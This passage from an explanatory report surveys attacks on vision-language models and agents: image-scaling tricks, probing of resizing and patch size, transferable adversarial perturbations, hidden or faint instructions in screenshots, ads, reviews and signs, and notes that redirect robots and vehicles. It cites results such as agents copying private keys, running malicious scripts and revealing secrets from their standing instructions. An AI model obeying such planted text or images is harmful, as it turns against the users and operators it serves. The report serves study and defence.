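Such pairs rarely occur by accident. None of 200 benchmark pictures had a size that the model's software would reduce by a whole-number factor. After the team resized the pictures to fit, it could build pairs from 48 of them, but the marks were clearly legible in only eight. Saving a picture as a JPEG can break the match. A model that receives the picture at full size is not affected.

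Cakiroglu and colleagues built the pairs to test whether systems detect when visual evidence is missing, and did not try them as attacks. But an attacker can choose the size of an upload, so a supplier could in principle add a mark to a scanned invoice that the clerk can see and the assistant cannot. In the terms used earlier, this would make the model's input incomplete, while Trail of Bits' hidden instructions make it unsound.

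Their audit is also relevant to the older attack, because none of the open models' image software they examined uses OpenCV or TensorFlow for resizing. It offers Pillow and torchvision instead, and participants in Quiring and colleagues' study always noticed the hidden pictures when the attack targeted Pillow. Commercial services may use something else, and Trail of Bits' success with Google's products suggests that at least some did in 2025.

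### Working out how a service resizes pictures

To make a precise attack, the attacker must know the final size and the resizing method. Xiao and colleagues inferred both by sending the service pictures that each hid four animals, with each animal designed to appear under a different combination of size and method. The animal the service reported showed which combination it used. Covering 100 sizes and six methods took 150 pictures and a few minutes. Trail of Bits used test patterns such as checkerboards and concentric circles, which different methods distort in recognisable ways.

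In *Steal the Patch Size*, Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) found a way to work out the size of the patches a model divides an image into. They showed models a six-by-six grid of coloured squares and asked how many squares it had on each side. A person can answer easily whatever the size of the squares. But when the edges of the squares line up with the edges of the patches, each patch contains a single colour, and the model has much more difficulty detecting the boundaries between squares.

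Accuracy therefore drops at regular intervals as the squares grow. For Claude 3.7 and Claude 4.5, it fell at multiples of 14 pixels, which suggests that their patches are 14 pixels wide. That is half the 28-pixel width Anthropic gives for one visual token, so Claude may combine four patches into each token, as Gemma 4 does with nine.

GPT-4o showed no regular drops at first, because it resized every picture to the same dimensions. When the researchers put the grid on a larger blank canvas, the drops returned, and further tests indicated a fixed size of 512 by 512 pixels with patches 16 pixels wide. One sweep through about 40 sizes of square, with about 200 pictures at each size, costs roughly $10 to $50. A model like GPT-4o requires several sweeps on canvases of different sizes. Some of this information is now free, since Anthropic and OpenAI publish patch sizes in their developer guides.

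Beyond scaling attacks, Hu and colleagues used the settings to design perturbations that would survive one model's resizing but not another's. The resulting images' success rate rose from 78.5% to 86.5% against GPT-4o and fell from 13.5% to 4.5% against Claude 3.7. An attacker could therefore target one company's assistant with an image, and someone who checked that image with another company's assistant would probably find nothing wrong.

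## Small changes that make a model perceive something else

A picture that resizing leaves intact can still mislead the model at the next step, in the vision encoder. An attacker can alter a photograph so slightly that a person barely notices and still make the encoder represent it as a picture of something else.

Researchers call such a picture an *adversarial example*. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines it as a natural-looking input made by slightly changing a real one so that a model gives the wrong output. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first reported the effect in neural networks in 2013. They found that changes too small for people to see could make an image classifier mislabel a photograph. Other classifiers often mislabeled the same altered photograph, even if they had a different design or different training data.

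### How tiny changes add up

A digital picture usually stores each pixel as three numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. Raising one of these numbers by 1 makes no visible difference. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that changes this small can have a large effect on a classifier if every number changes at once in a coordinated way.

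The simplest kind of classifier multiplies each colour value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the attacker raises every value that has a positive weight by a small amount ε and lowers every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. All the changes then push the total in the same direction. If there are *n* values and the average size of a weight is *m*, the total shifts by

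ε × *m* × *n*.

A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If the scale runs from 0 to 1 and ε is one step, or 1/255, the total shifts by about 590*m*, as much as if 590 values of average weight moved from one end of the scale to the other. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights were equally large, random changes would typically shift the total by only about 1.5*m*, which is why ordinary noise in a photograph does so little harm.

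Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a simple classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. They used a large ε, a quarter of the full range of pixel values. The classifier's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, although a person could still read the digits.

A neural network does more than add up weighted values, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that common designs behave enough like a simple sum for the same trick to work. Their *fast gradient sign method* calculates, for each colour value, whether raising it would increase or reduce the network's error. It then moves every value by ε in the harmful direction:

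change = ε × sign(∇ₓ*J*),

where *J* is the error and ∇ₓ*J* is its slope with respect to each colour value. A single calculation of this kind, with changes of less than 1% of the range, was enough to change the label that GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time, gave to a photograph.

### Moving a picture's encoding towards a target

A vision-language model writes free text, so an attacker has no fixed list of labels to aim for. The usual approach is to aim at the encoding. The attacker chooses a *source* picture for people to see and a *target*, which is what the model should perceive. Zhang and colleagues look for the picture *x* that makes

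Σ Sim(*f*(*x*), *f*(target)) as large as possible, while |*x* − source| ≤ ε for every colour value.

Here *f* is a vision encoder, the sum covers several encoders, and Sim measures how closely two encodings point in the same direction. Software improves the picture in small steps. After each step, it pulls back any colour value that has moved more than ε from the original. The researchers ran 15,000 steps, but most of the benefit came in the first 10,000.

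Their encoders were versions of CLIP, a family of public models trained to give a picture and its caption similar encodings, so a target can be a phrase as well as a picture.

Their usual limit was 8/255, which means each colour value can rise or fall by at most eight steps, about 3% of the range. Many other studies allow 16/255, about 6%.

The limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker can change every pixel in the picture. People may still notice the changes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their perturbations are fairly obvious, especially in high-resolution pictures, while others are hard to see.

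### Why the attacks work on closed models

The attacker needs the model's weights to work out whether to raise or lower each colour value, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep theirs secret. The attacker therefore builds the picture on *surrogate models*, public models that stand in for the closed one, and then submits it to the target. If it still works, the attack *transfers*.

Attacks can transfer between models because different encoders represent pictures in similar ways. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the layers of two CLIP models with those of two open vision-language models. Some of the closest matches were between late layers before the final one. Earlier attacks had mostly targeted the surrogate's final layer, and an attack on several late layers transferred better.

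Zhang and colleagues started with random noise rather than a photograph and adjusted it to match the words "Elon Musk is smoking". The result contained a figure resembling Musk with a cigarette and legible fragments of the words. When they asked xAI's assistant Grok to base a new image on it, Grok produced a realistic picture of Musk smoking. The perturbation seems to have contained something like a faint drawing of the target, which any similar encoder could recognise.

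Part of the perturbation an attacker calculates on a surrogate works only on that surrogate. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, argue that this part consists mainly of very fine detail, so they filter it out of each step before changing the picture. Attackers also use several surrogates at once and randomly crop or resize the picture during the calculation to keep the perturbation from depending on one encoder's quirks. Perturbations that cause misrecognition transfer more reliably than those meant to jailbreak a model.

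These methods usually require a new calculation for each picture. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a single perturbation that pushes a model towards seeing the same target, such as a cat, in many different photographs. On photographs not used to make the perturbation, its success rate was higher than that of the best earlier reusable method by 23.7 percentage points on GPT-4o and 19.9 on Gemini 2.0. Both models are now old, but the approach would suit a seller who wants to alter every picture in a catalogue.

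### The perception oracle and its limits

Zhang and colleagues first asked what an attacker could do with complete control over what a model perceives. They call this imaginary attacker the *perception oracle*. The oracle chooses one picture for people to see and another for the model to receive, and sometimes writes the question. The model answers as it normally would about the picture it received. For example, to make a model identify one person as another, the oracle shows people the first person and gives the model a photograph of the second.

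Even the oracle cannot obtain every answer. For example, no picture would lead an honest model with access to live news to answer "who died today?" with the false claim that Elon Musk did. But the oracle can get round this if it also writes the question. It shows people a headline about the death of a famous billionaire, gives the model a photograph of Musk, and asks "who is it?" The model correctly names Musk, and anyone who reads the answer below the headline wrongly concludes that he has died.

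A real perturbation only approximates this swap, so if the oracle can't achieve a result, a real attack of this kind can't either. An attacker can use the oracle to choose which combination of source, target and question to try.

Zhang and colleagues call the result *AI authority laundering*, because the attack relies on people's trust in the model to make the attacker's claim credible. Training the model to be more honest doesn't prevent this, since the model already honestly reports what it perceives.

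### Historical photographs

The team then tested real perturbations on commercial models, deliberately using a basic, long-known method. In one test, they altered eight photographs of historical events, including the first moon landing and the attacks of 11 September 2001, to match the phrase "fake news". They asked six models about each photograph five times, and another model sorted the replies.

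| Model | Replies that called the event fake |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% |

The researchers write that all the models except Claude were fooled in most cases, but Qwen's rate is also below half. Each percentage comes from only 40 replies.

The models may also have been responding partly to the perturbation itself. ChatGPT said that the moon-landing picture looked altered or synthetic, and it had in fact been altered. In a separate demonstration, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT insisted that an original portrait and its perturbed copy showed two different people, but all three could tell which image had been manipulated. The published table has no comparison with the original photographs or with photographs containing ordinary noise, so it is hard to know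 how much of the effect came from the "fake news" target.

### Faces, products and medicines

The identity test is stronger evidence, because detecting noise alone would not lead a model to name a particular person. The researchers used photographs of ten public figures, including Beyoncé, Jackie Chan and Taylor Swift, and altered each one to match each of the other nine, producing 90 pictures. They left out GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which refuse to identify people.

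| Model | Failed to name the real person | Named the intended person |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 95.6% | 54.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 87.8% | 48.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.6% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.4% | 22.2% |

Hiding who someone is was therefore much easier than making the model name a chosen person. With a change of 4/255, the models almost never named the chosen person, and a change of 16/255 worked much better than one of 8/255. Swaps between people of the same gender also succeeded more often, but ten celebrities are too few to establish a pattern.

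Smaller demonstrations suggest what an attacker might gain. All the models recommended a $440 Casio watch over a $50 one, but all switched to the cheaper watch after the researchers altered its photograph to match a Rolex. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, recommended a toy watch made of candy whose picture the researchers had altered to match an Apple Watch. They also altered a picture of Roaccutane, an acne drug that causes birth defects, to match a prenatal supplement. Five models said in every trial that it was safe during pregnancy, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug. Each example uses one altered picture, so they show that the attack is possible but not how often it would work.

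An agent that checks its first impression of a picture with a reverse image search could find false confirmation. Google's reverse image search returned results about Musk for an altered photograph of Donald Trump.

In another test, a Google image generator refused every request to depict public figures smoking a cigar by a pool. After the researchers altered the photographs to match computer-generated faces, it accepted 86 of 100 requests, and most of the new pictures still showed the real person. The researchers suggest that the safety check relies on the photograph's encoding, while the part that draws the new picture follows the photograph's visible content.

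### Why text gets in the way

Pictures with prominent text were harder to attack, probably because the models read text well. The medicine packet needed a limit of 32/255, four times the usual one. When Zhang and colleagues altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every model.

Altering the whole screenshot worked better. In every trial, Grok and Qwen then named Musk as the subject of an article about a drug arrest. With a second article, about the death of the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki, five of the six models named Musk every time, although Ahn's name was in the headline. But when the researchers asked what the first article said about the person, the model read the headline and found the correct name.

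This makes a scanned invoice a poor target, because almost everything on it is text and the clerk's question directs the model to that text. The tests also replaced the general subject of a picture, rather than changing only one amount on a page. The method is better suited to product photographs and portraits, where the model has little else to rely on.

A long answer can also expose the attack. Grok recommended a pair of worn-out, unbranded shoes and praised their "Air Jordan styling", which would puzzle anyone looking at the photograph. An attacker who controls the question can reduce this risk by asking for a one-sentence answer.

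### Results from autumn 2026

More elaborate methods have since achieved higher success rates on newer models. The most recent targets are among the five commercial models that Jia, Qin and colleagues tested in August for *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026). Nie and colleagues attacked a wider range of models, and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy reported the highest single success rate in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026).

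All three teams measured success in roughly the same way. The model under attack describes both the altered picture and the target picture, and another model scores the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. An attack succeeds if the score reaches a threshold.

| Study | Models | Limit on change | Threshold | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16/255 | 0.5 | 66.7% on average (55.7% to 81.2%) |
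| Nie and colleagues | Ten, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 | 16/255 | 0.5 | 77.1% on average (62.3% to 85.7%) |
| Nie and colleagues | Six of the same ten | 8/255 | 0.5 | 47.7% on average (25% to 59%) |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16/255 | 0.3 | 97%, 85% and 70% |

The 97% success rate for GPT-5 was measured on only 100 pairs of pictures, with a generous threshold for success. The researchers chose three keywords for each target, and GPT-5's description matched all three in 22% of cases. Many of the successes must therefore have conveyed only part of the target. To reach 97%, the researchers also sent GPT-5 about 120 queries for each picture, though a version of the method that never queried GPT-5 reached 93%.

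Results for the same attack can differ widely between studies. Using M-Attack, an older method, Jia and colleagues measured a success rate of 42.5% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured 9% on the same model, even though they set a lower threshold for counting an attack as successful. The teams used different surrogate models and numbers of pictures, which may account for the gap. A model's score in one study is therefore a poor guide to its general safety.

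Nie and colleagues also tested the attack without comparing descriptions, by asking six models ordinary questions about photographs. Average accuracy fell from 60.7% with the originals to 16.1% with the altered versions. Letting a model reason for longer did not reliably help. With GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with a high level of reasoning, as might be expected if the extra reasoning starts from a misperceived image.

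These perturbations also usually still work after the pictures are saved as JPEGs. In a smaller test by Jia and colleagues, this lowered the average success rate only from 85.5% to 80.3%.

Two things limit what these figures show about everyday use. Most of them allow twice the change that Zhang and colleagues usually did, and the success rate drops sharply at 8/255. Jia and colleagues and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also used source pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, far smaller than a phone photograph. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since the August tests, but success rates this high across so many companies' models make it unlikely that the weakness is limited to one product or has since disappeared.

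### Why people and models differ

Many small changes can add up to a large effect on a model's output, but this doesn't explain why the model is sensitive to those patterns in the first place. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed an explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). Training rewards a classifier for using anything that predicts the right label, whether or not a person would notice it. Some faint patterns in photographs predict the label, but a tiny change can reverse them. Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns *non-robust features*.

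For a task with two labels, *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, a feature *f* is useful if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) over many pictures *x* is above zero. It is non-robust if an attacker can push that average below zero by slightly changing each picture.

In their main experiment, the researchers altered ordinary photographs so that a classifier assigned each one a randomly chosen label, which they then recorded as correct. A photograph of a dog might be labeled "cat", so the labels looked random to a person. The researchers trained a new classifier on these pictures alone and tested it on normal photographs with their true labels. On CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten categories, it was right about 63% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

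The perturbations were the only thing in the training pictures that matched the labels, so they must have contained real information about what cats and dogs look like, even though people couldn't see it. This also helps explain transfer, since two models trained on similar photographs are likely to learn the same faint patterns.

Preetum Nakkiran replied the same year that some adversarial examples are simply bugs. He made perturbations that fooled one classifier but did not transfer well to others, and a new classifier trained on them learned nothing useful. Both findings can be true, because a model can have flaws of its own as well as patterns it shares with other models. An attacker who has to rely on surrogates needs to exploit the shared patterns. Yuan and colleagues' filter relies on the same distinction when it removes what is peculiar to the surrogate.

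### Whether people are affected too

If the patterns are real, people might also respond to them slightly. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues tested this in 2018. They built perturbations that fooled several image classifiers at once and added them to photographs. Volunteers saw each photograph for less than a tenth of a second and chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". They made more mistakes when the perturbation was designed to make classifiers choose the wrong label than when the same perturbation was added upside down, so noise alone cannot explain the additional mistakes.

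People who look at a picture so briefly don't have time to examine it, so the result might not apply to normal viewing. In a 2023 study, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit. They showed people two altered copies of the same photograph, of a vase for example, and asked which looked more like a cat. Neither did, but people chose the copy altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no colour value had changed by more than two steps out of 255.

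Human and machine vision therefore overlap more than early work on adversarial examples suggested, but the effect on people is small. It slightly biases their choice when they must pick between two nearly identical pictures, while a similar change can make a model confidently describe something else. Someone who inspects an altered product photograph will still see the product.

### Sound

A recording is also a list of numbers, so an attacker can alter it in much the same way. In *Hidden Voice Commands*, published in 2016, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues distorted spoken commands until people could no longer understand them but a phone's voice assistant still obeyed. A person nearby would still have heard a strange noise. In *DolphinAttack*, published the following year, researchers at Zhejiang University sent commands as ultrasound, which people cannot hear. The microphone's electronics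 turned the signal back into ordinary speech for the assistant, so the conversion step created the hidden content, as it does in a scaling attack.

In 2018 Carlini and David Wagner applied the optimisation method to speech recognition. They could alter almost any recording very slightly so that DeepSpeech, an open speech-recognition program, transcribed it as a sentence of their choice. They needed full access to the program, and the effect disappeared when they played the recording through a loudspeaker.

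Newer assistants can process sound directly, without first transcribing it. In 2025 Vinu Sankar Sadasivan and colleagues attacked Qwen2-Audio, an open model of this kind, in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*. Their altered sounds could make it respond as if someone had spoken its wake phrase or asked it to change a calendar event. The attacks also worked when the sounds were played aloud, so a sound playing in a room could affect another person's assistant. This is an advance on the 2018 result, but the researchers had access to the model's weights when they built the sounds, so their result is weaker evidence about closed commercial assistants than the transfer results for images.

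## Written instructions inside images and on screens

An attacker can also write an instruction directly into a picture. The words may be too faint for most people to notice, or people may see them but take them for decoration, an advertisement or another user's comment. A model may act on either kind, though only text too faint to read is strictly a view mismatch.

### A label that overrides the object

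In 2021 OpenAI showed that writing could easily mislead CLIP, a family of models that attackers now often use as surrogates. In the best-known example, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note on it as an iPod.

The explanation came from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), which studied CLIP's neurons, the small units that make up a neural network. Some of these neurons respond to an idea in any form. One responds to a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responds to both piggy banks and rows of dollar signs, so adding dollar signs to a photograph of a poodle made CLIP label the dog a piggy bank. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* named these *typographic attacks* and noted that they require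 only pen and paper.

CLIP had to choose one label from a list. Better-worded labels greatly reduced the errors, which suggests that it had detected both the apple and the note. A current vision-language model can describe the picture as an apple with a note on it. The greater danger now is that the model reads the note correctly and treats it as an instruction.

### From a screenshot to a command

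For an agent that works from screenshots, obeying an instruction takes several steps. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, divide such an agent into a model *M*, a parser *P* and an environment *T*, which is the computer it controls:

output = *M*(screenshot, task, history)

action = *P*(output)

new state = *T*(old state, action).

The parser is the software that turns correctly formatted text from the model, such as a command to click at certain coordinates, into an action.

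An attack can fail at any of these steps. The model may overlook the text on the screen or treat it as page content rather than an instruction. It may describe the attacker's action in a sentence when the parser requires a command. Even a correct command can fail if the wrong window is active or the agent lacks permission.

Liu and colleagues measured these losses with an image of 700 by 500 pixels on web pages that the agent visited during a harmless task. The image was a perturbation, calculated with full access to each model, that made the model write a particular command, such as one to copy the user's private key or delete a folder. It contained no readable instruction. The team combined 15 such attacks with two web pages, four user tasks and five small open models, giving 600 cases.

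| Model | Wrote the command | Parser accepted it | Attack took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All five | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

Judging by the models' text alone would overestimate the damage about fourfold. UI-TARS wrote the attacker's command every time but never carried out an attack, because it clicked in the wrong places or repeated itself. EvoCUA often kept inspecting the page without acting.

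The parser caused only part of the first drop. The first column seems to come from tests on stored screenshots, and the other two from live web pages, where the browser could crop or compress the image. The image also depended heavily on its position. In a separate test, it worked in 11 of 12 trials at the position the team had trained it for, and in none of 96 when they moved it.

The user tasks made the attack easier because they all required the agent to open a terminal, the window for typing commands. In one successful run, the agent copied the file the attacker wanted and then went back to the user's task, so a user who checked only whether the job was finished would have found nothing wrong.

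### Telling the model how to begin its answer

In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) attacked closed commercial models with readable text. In their tests, a user asked an ordinary question about a scanned document, and the attacker could only add a line of text to the image.

Among earlier methods, perturbations built on surrogate models produced the exact tool call the attacker wanted in at most 10% of cases, and written instructions explaining the attacker's goal succeeded in at most 18% on commercial models. The results from autumn 2026 showed that perturbations are much better at making a model mistake one object for another. A tool call is harder to produce because one wrong character in the tool's name or settings can make it fail.

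Chen and colleagues' line tells the model to begin its reply with a particular piece of text, without explaining the goal. The text is the call itself if the attacker wants a tool call, or the start of a sentence that would reveal a secret, which the model often finishes. The model can do this and still answer the user's question. This change alone raised the average success rate for tool calls across six models from 8.7% to 31.7%.

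The team then had Claude Opus 4.6 rewrite the line repeatedly, using the target model's replies to judge which versions came closest, and kept a library of wordings that had worked before. With these changes, the attack produced the exact tool call for 47 of 100 documents on GPT-5.5, 47 on Claude Opus 4.7 and 85 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It succeeded more often at extracting personal information from the models' standing instructions (99%, 90% and 99%, respectively), even though those instructions told the models not to reveal it.

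These rates allow up to 1,600 tries for each document, so they don't show how often a single image would work. Without the rewriting, the best wordings from the library produced the tool call only 6% of the time on GPT-5.5 and Claude. But an attacker can do the rewriting in advance. A finished line still worked 30% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini when it was put on a different document and the model was asked a different question. Lines developed on Claude worked 20% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini.

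In their tests, Chen and colleagues put the image in the user's own message. A computer-using agent may instead receive screenshots as tool results, which developers train models to trust less than user messages. The researchers expect the attack to be weaker in that case but did not test it.

The researchers tested a setting modelled on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, connected to the chat service Discord. A stranger in the chat tried to make the agent overwrite one of its configuration files. OpenClaw loads these files whenever it starts, so a sentence added to one becomes part of the agent's standing instructions until someone removes it. Text messages alone never succeeded against GPT-5.5 and succeeded 32% of the time against Gemini. Adding an image raised the success rate to 90% for GPT-5.5 and 100% for Gemini. The researchers then tried one attack on a real installation using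 Gemini, and the agent downloaded and ran a malicious script.

None of seven simple defences brought the success rate for tool calls close to zero on all three commercial models. The researchers had designed the images against undefended models, so an attacker who adapted to a defence might succeed more often.

### Advertisements and other people's comments

Websites and apps let outsiders post advertisements, product pictures and comments. Two unrelated teams studied attacks that use this content, and both named their method MIRAGE.

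*MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a dishonest advertiser controls an area of about 300 by 300 pixels on an otherwise trustworthy web page. The advertiser wants the agent to take a specific next step, such as clicking a button in the advertisement when the user has asked it to add a programme to a watchlist.

The method uses an image generator to redraw the advertisement slightly, then adds small changes to its darkest pixels, where people are less likely to see them. As in AgentHijack, the finished picture contains no written instruction. Making each picture took about an hour.

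The researchers tested the pictures on 163 tasks with SeeAct, a web agent that first describes its next step in words and then finds the matching button or link. With four open models, the agent described the attacker's step in 95.0% to 98.3% of cases and also selected the matching button or link in 70.2% to 97.2%. When the same small area held plain written instructions instead, the agent described the attacker's step in only 16.0% to 35.6% of cases.

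These very high rates depend on full access to the model, and the four models, including LLaVA-1.6 and Llama 3.2, are now old. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limited effectiveness against closed models.

They also showed 30 people pairs of screenshots, one from their attack and one from a rival method, and asked which looked malicious. They write that people picked theirs only eight times, but the counts in their table add up to 22 of 300. Both figures are low, so the attack screenshots looked less suspicious than the alternatives, some of which contained obvious pop-ups or commands. But the test doesn't show that people would take the attack screenshots for normal advertisements.

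*MIRAGE* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies comments, reviews and messages in mobile apps. In its example, a user asks an agent to find reviews that mention a phone's battery life, and a fake review leads the agent to tap "Add to Cart". A person can read the same text but would see it as one customer's opinion.

The team started with 96 screenshots from ten apps, including Amazon, WhatsApp and TikTok. Software located the areas that ordinary users can fill, a language model wrote a suitable comment for each one, and an image editor drew it in the app's style. This produced 1,111 altered screenshots with 11 aims. Success rates ranged from 23.0% for Qwen3-VL-32B to 30.2% for GPT-4o mini.

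The attacker's aim affected success far more than the choice of model did. Comments that asked the agent to wait or follow a link were in the most successful group, where success rates reached 88%. Those that tried to make it tap something else in the app, follow an account or grant a permission worked 17% to 26% of the time. Success also varied by app, averaging 43% on Amazon, which fills much of the screen with reviews, and 20% on TikTok.

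The researchers didn't measure how often the agents took the same action on unaltered screens, so some of these successes may have been ordinary mistakes. They also tested only one step at a time, so an agent might have corrected itself later.

### Why a convincing fake works no better

Guo and colleagues found essentially no relationship between how realistic their screenshots looked and how many agents they misled, although they had expected that a filter might catch attacks by looking for text that seemed out of place. They had a language model rate the realism of 200 screenshots and compared the ratings with the share of the five agents that each one misled. The correlation was −0.03.

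However, the measure of realism was poor. Three people who rated a set of screenshots barely agreed with one another, and the language model's ratings matched theirs only weakly. Errors like these can hide a weak relationship, so the result rules out only a strong one.

If realism doesn't affect whether an attack succeeds, filtering out the least convincing screenshots will leave others that are just as dangerous. The researchers also asked a small vision-language model to identify altered screens. It caught 58.7% of them but wrongly flagged 36.5% of the genuine ones, which is far too many for everyday use.

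Guo and colleagues conclude that filtering by visual quality cannot reliably stop these attacks. Their evidence, from one small classifier, is weak, but the way a real attack would work also supports the conclusion. The researchers had to paint their comments onto stored screenshots, which can leave traces. A real attacker would just post the comment, and the app would display it like any other, with no visual flaw to find. A defence therefore has to consider what the comment asks for and whether the agent's next action fits the user's request.

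### Text too faint to notice

An attacker who can't pass the text off as a comment can try to make it hard to see. In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib of Brave described such an attack on the AI browser Comet in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*. Brave had earlier attacked Comet with hidden page text. This time, they wrote the instructions in faint light blue on a yellow background. When a user took a screenshot of the page and asked about it, Comet read the instructions and followed them as if they came from the user.

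These words are part of the picture, so a screenshot doesn't remove them as it does text hidden in a page's code. Chaikin and Sahib could not tell whether Comet used optical character recognition or the model read the picture directly.

Brave also found that another AI browser, Fellou, resisted some hidden instructions but followed visible ones on a web page. The user only had to ask Fellou to open the page, because the browser automatically sent the page's content to its model. Brave, which makes a competing browser, gave no success rates for either attack, so its report shows that the weaknesses existed but not how reliable the attacks were.

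Chen and colleagues measured how much an attacker loses by making the text less visible. The table shows success rates for tool calls.

| Model | Usual line | Letters 8 pixels high | Lowest contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47% | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 47% | 5% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 76% | 77% |

Against Claude and GPT-5.5, the attack worked only when a person could also read the text fairly easily. The line worked best at the top of the page, where a reader is likely to look first. Against Gemini, small or faint text worked almost as well as more visible text. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether people noticed the lines, so their results don't show how small or faint a line must be for a reader to miss it.

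The security vendor DeepKeep reported in July that an attack it calls InkJect affected GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5, according to *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026). The attacker puts instructions in an image in a public code repository, for instance as white text on a white background. In DeepKeep's example, a developer asked a model to add a simple information page to a website, and the model also added a login system that gave the attacker control of the site.

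DeepKeep says that tilting or distorting the text defeated scanners based on optical character recognition, while the models could still read it. This is plausible because a scanner and a vision-language model process a picture differently. But the report gives no success rates, and the company has a commercial interest in the problem.

DeepKeep's account seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that faint text failed completely on Claude and GPT-5.5, but the models and tasks were different. A coding agent building a feature from a repository normally finds instructions there, so it may be more likely to follow them than a model answering a question about a scanned form.

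### Signs that steer robots and vehicles

A camera can pick up printed text anywhere. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) considers assistants that use wearable cameras, which a misleading poster or sign could cause to give the wearer dangerous directions. When a model controls a machine, the sign can affect how the machine moves without a person acting on the model's answer.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) designed signs to mislead drones and vehicles. In one test, DriveLM, a driving system that used GPT-4o, correctly stopped for pedestrians even though someone was holding a sign that said "Proceed". When the researchers changed the sign's colours but kept the word, the system decided to drive on.

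They therefore searched for the best combination of wording, colour, font, size and position. Each sign had to work across several images of a scene, because an attacker can't know exactly what the camera will capture. In simulations, the signs succeeded in up to 72.8% of trials with a drone choosing where to land, 81.8% with DriveLM and 95.5% with a system that tracks objects from the air. On a real robotic vehicle, the success rate reached at least 87%. The attacker in these tests could query the model beforehand and knew its standing instructions, but an outsider might not have either advantage.

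A more recent study, *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026), used plain printed notes with no such search. The researchers photographed a table where a robot arm was supposed to put fruit in a blue basket. They placed one of 20 notes beside the baskets and asked three models what the robot should do. A harmless note wishing the reader a nice day never changed the result.

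Notes that looked like ordinary labels, such as one marking a common drop zone, never worked either. Notes presented as coming from an operator or a safety system succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, depending on how the researchers worded the robot's task.

Notes that proposed a new sorting rule always failed when the task simply named the blue basket. When the task spelled out the whole sorting rule, such notes succeeded in 38% of trials with Gemini, perhaps because they then had a rule to replace.

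The models also explained their decisions, and the explanation mentioned the note in 99.9% of successful attacks. The success rate is therefore almost exactly the share of trials in which the explanation mentioned the note, multiplied by the share of those trials in which the model followed it.

| Model | Mentioned the note | Obeyed when it did | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 27.0% |
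| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% |

GPT-4o mentioned the note less often than Gemini, but when it did, it followed the note more often. A model may read a note without mentioning it, so the first column only roughly measures how often each model noticed the note.

The tests used still photographs, and the robot never moved. Newer models may behave differently from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Covering all text in the photographs before the models received them stopped every attack, but a robot that sorts medicines or warehouse boxes may need to read the labels.

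## How these attacks relate to prompt injection and jailbreaks

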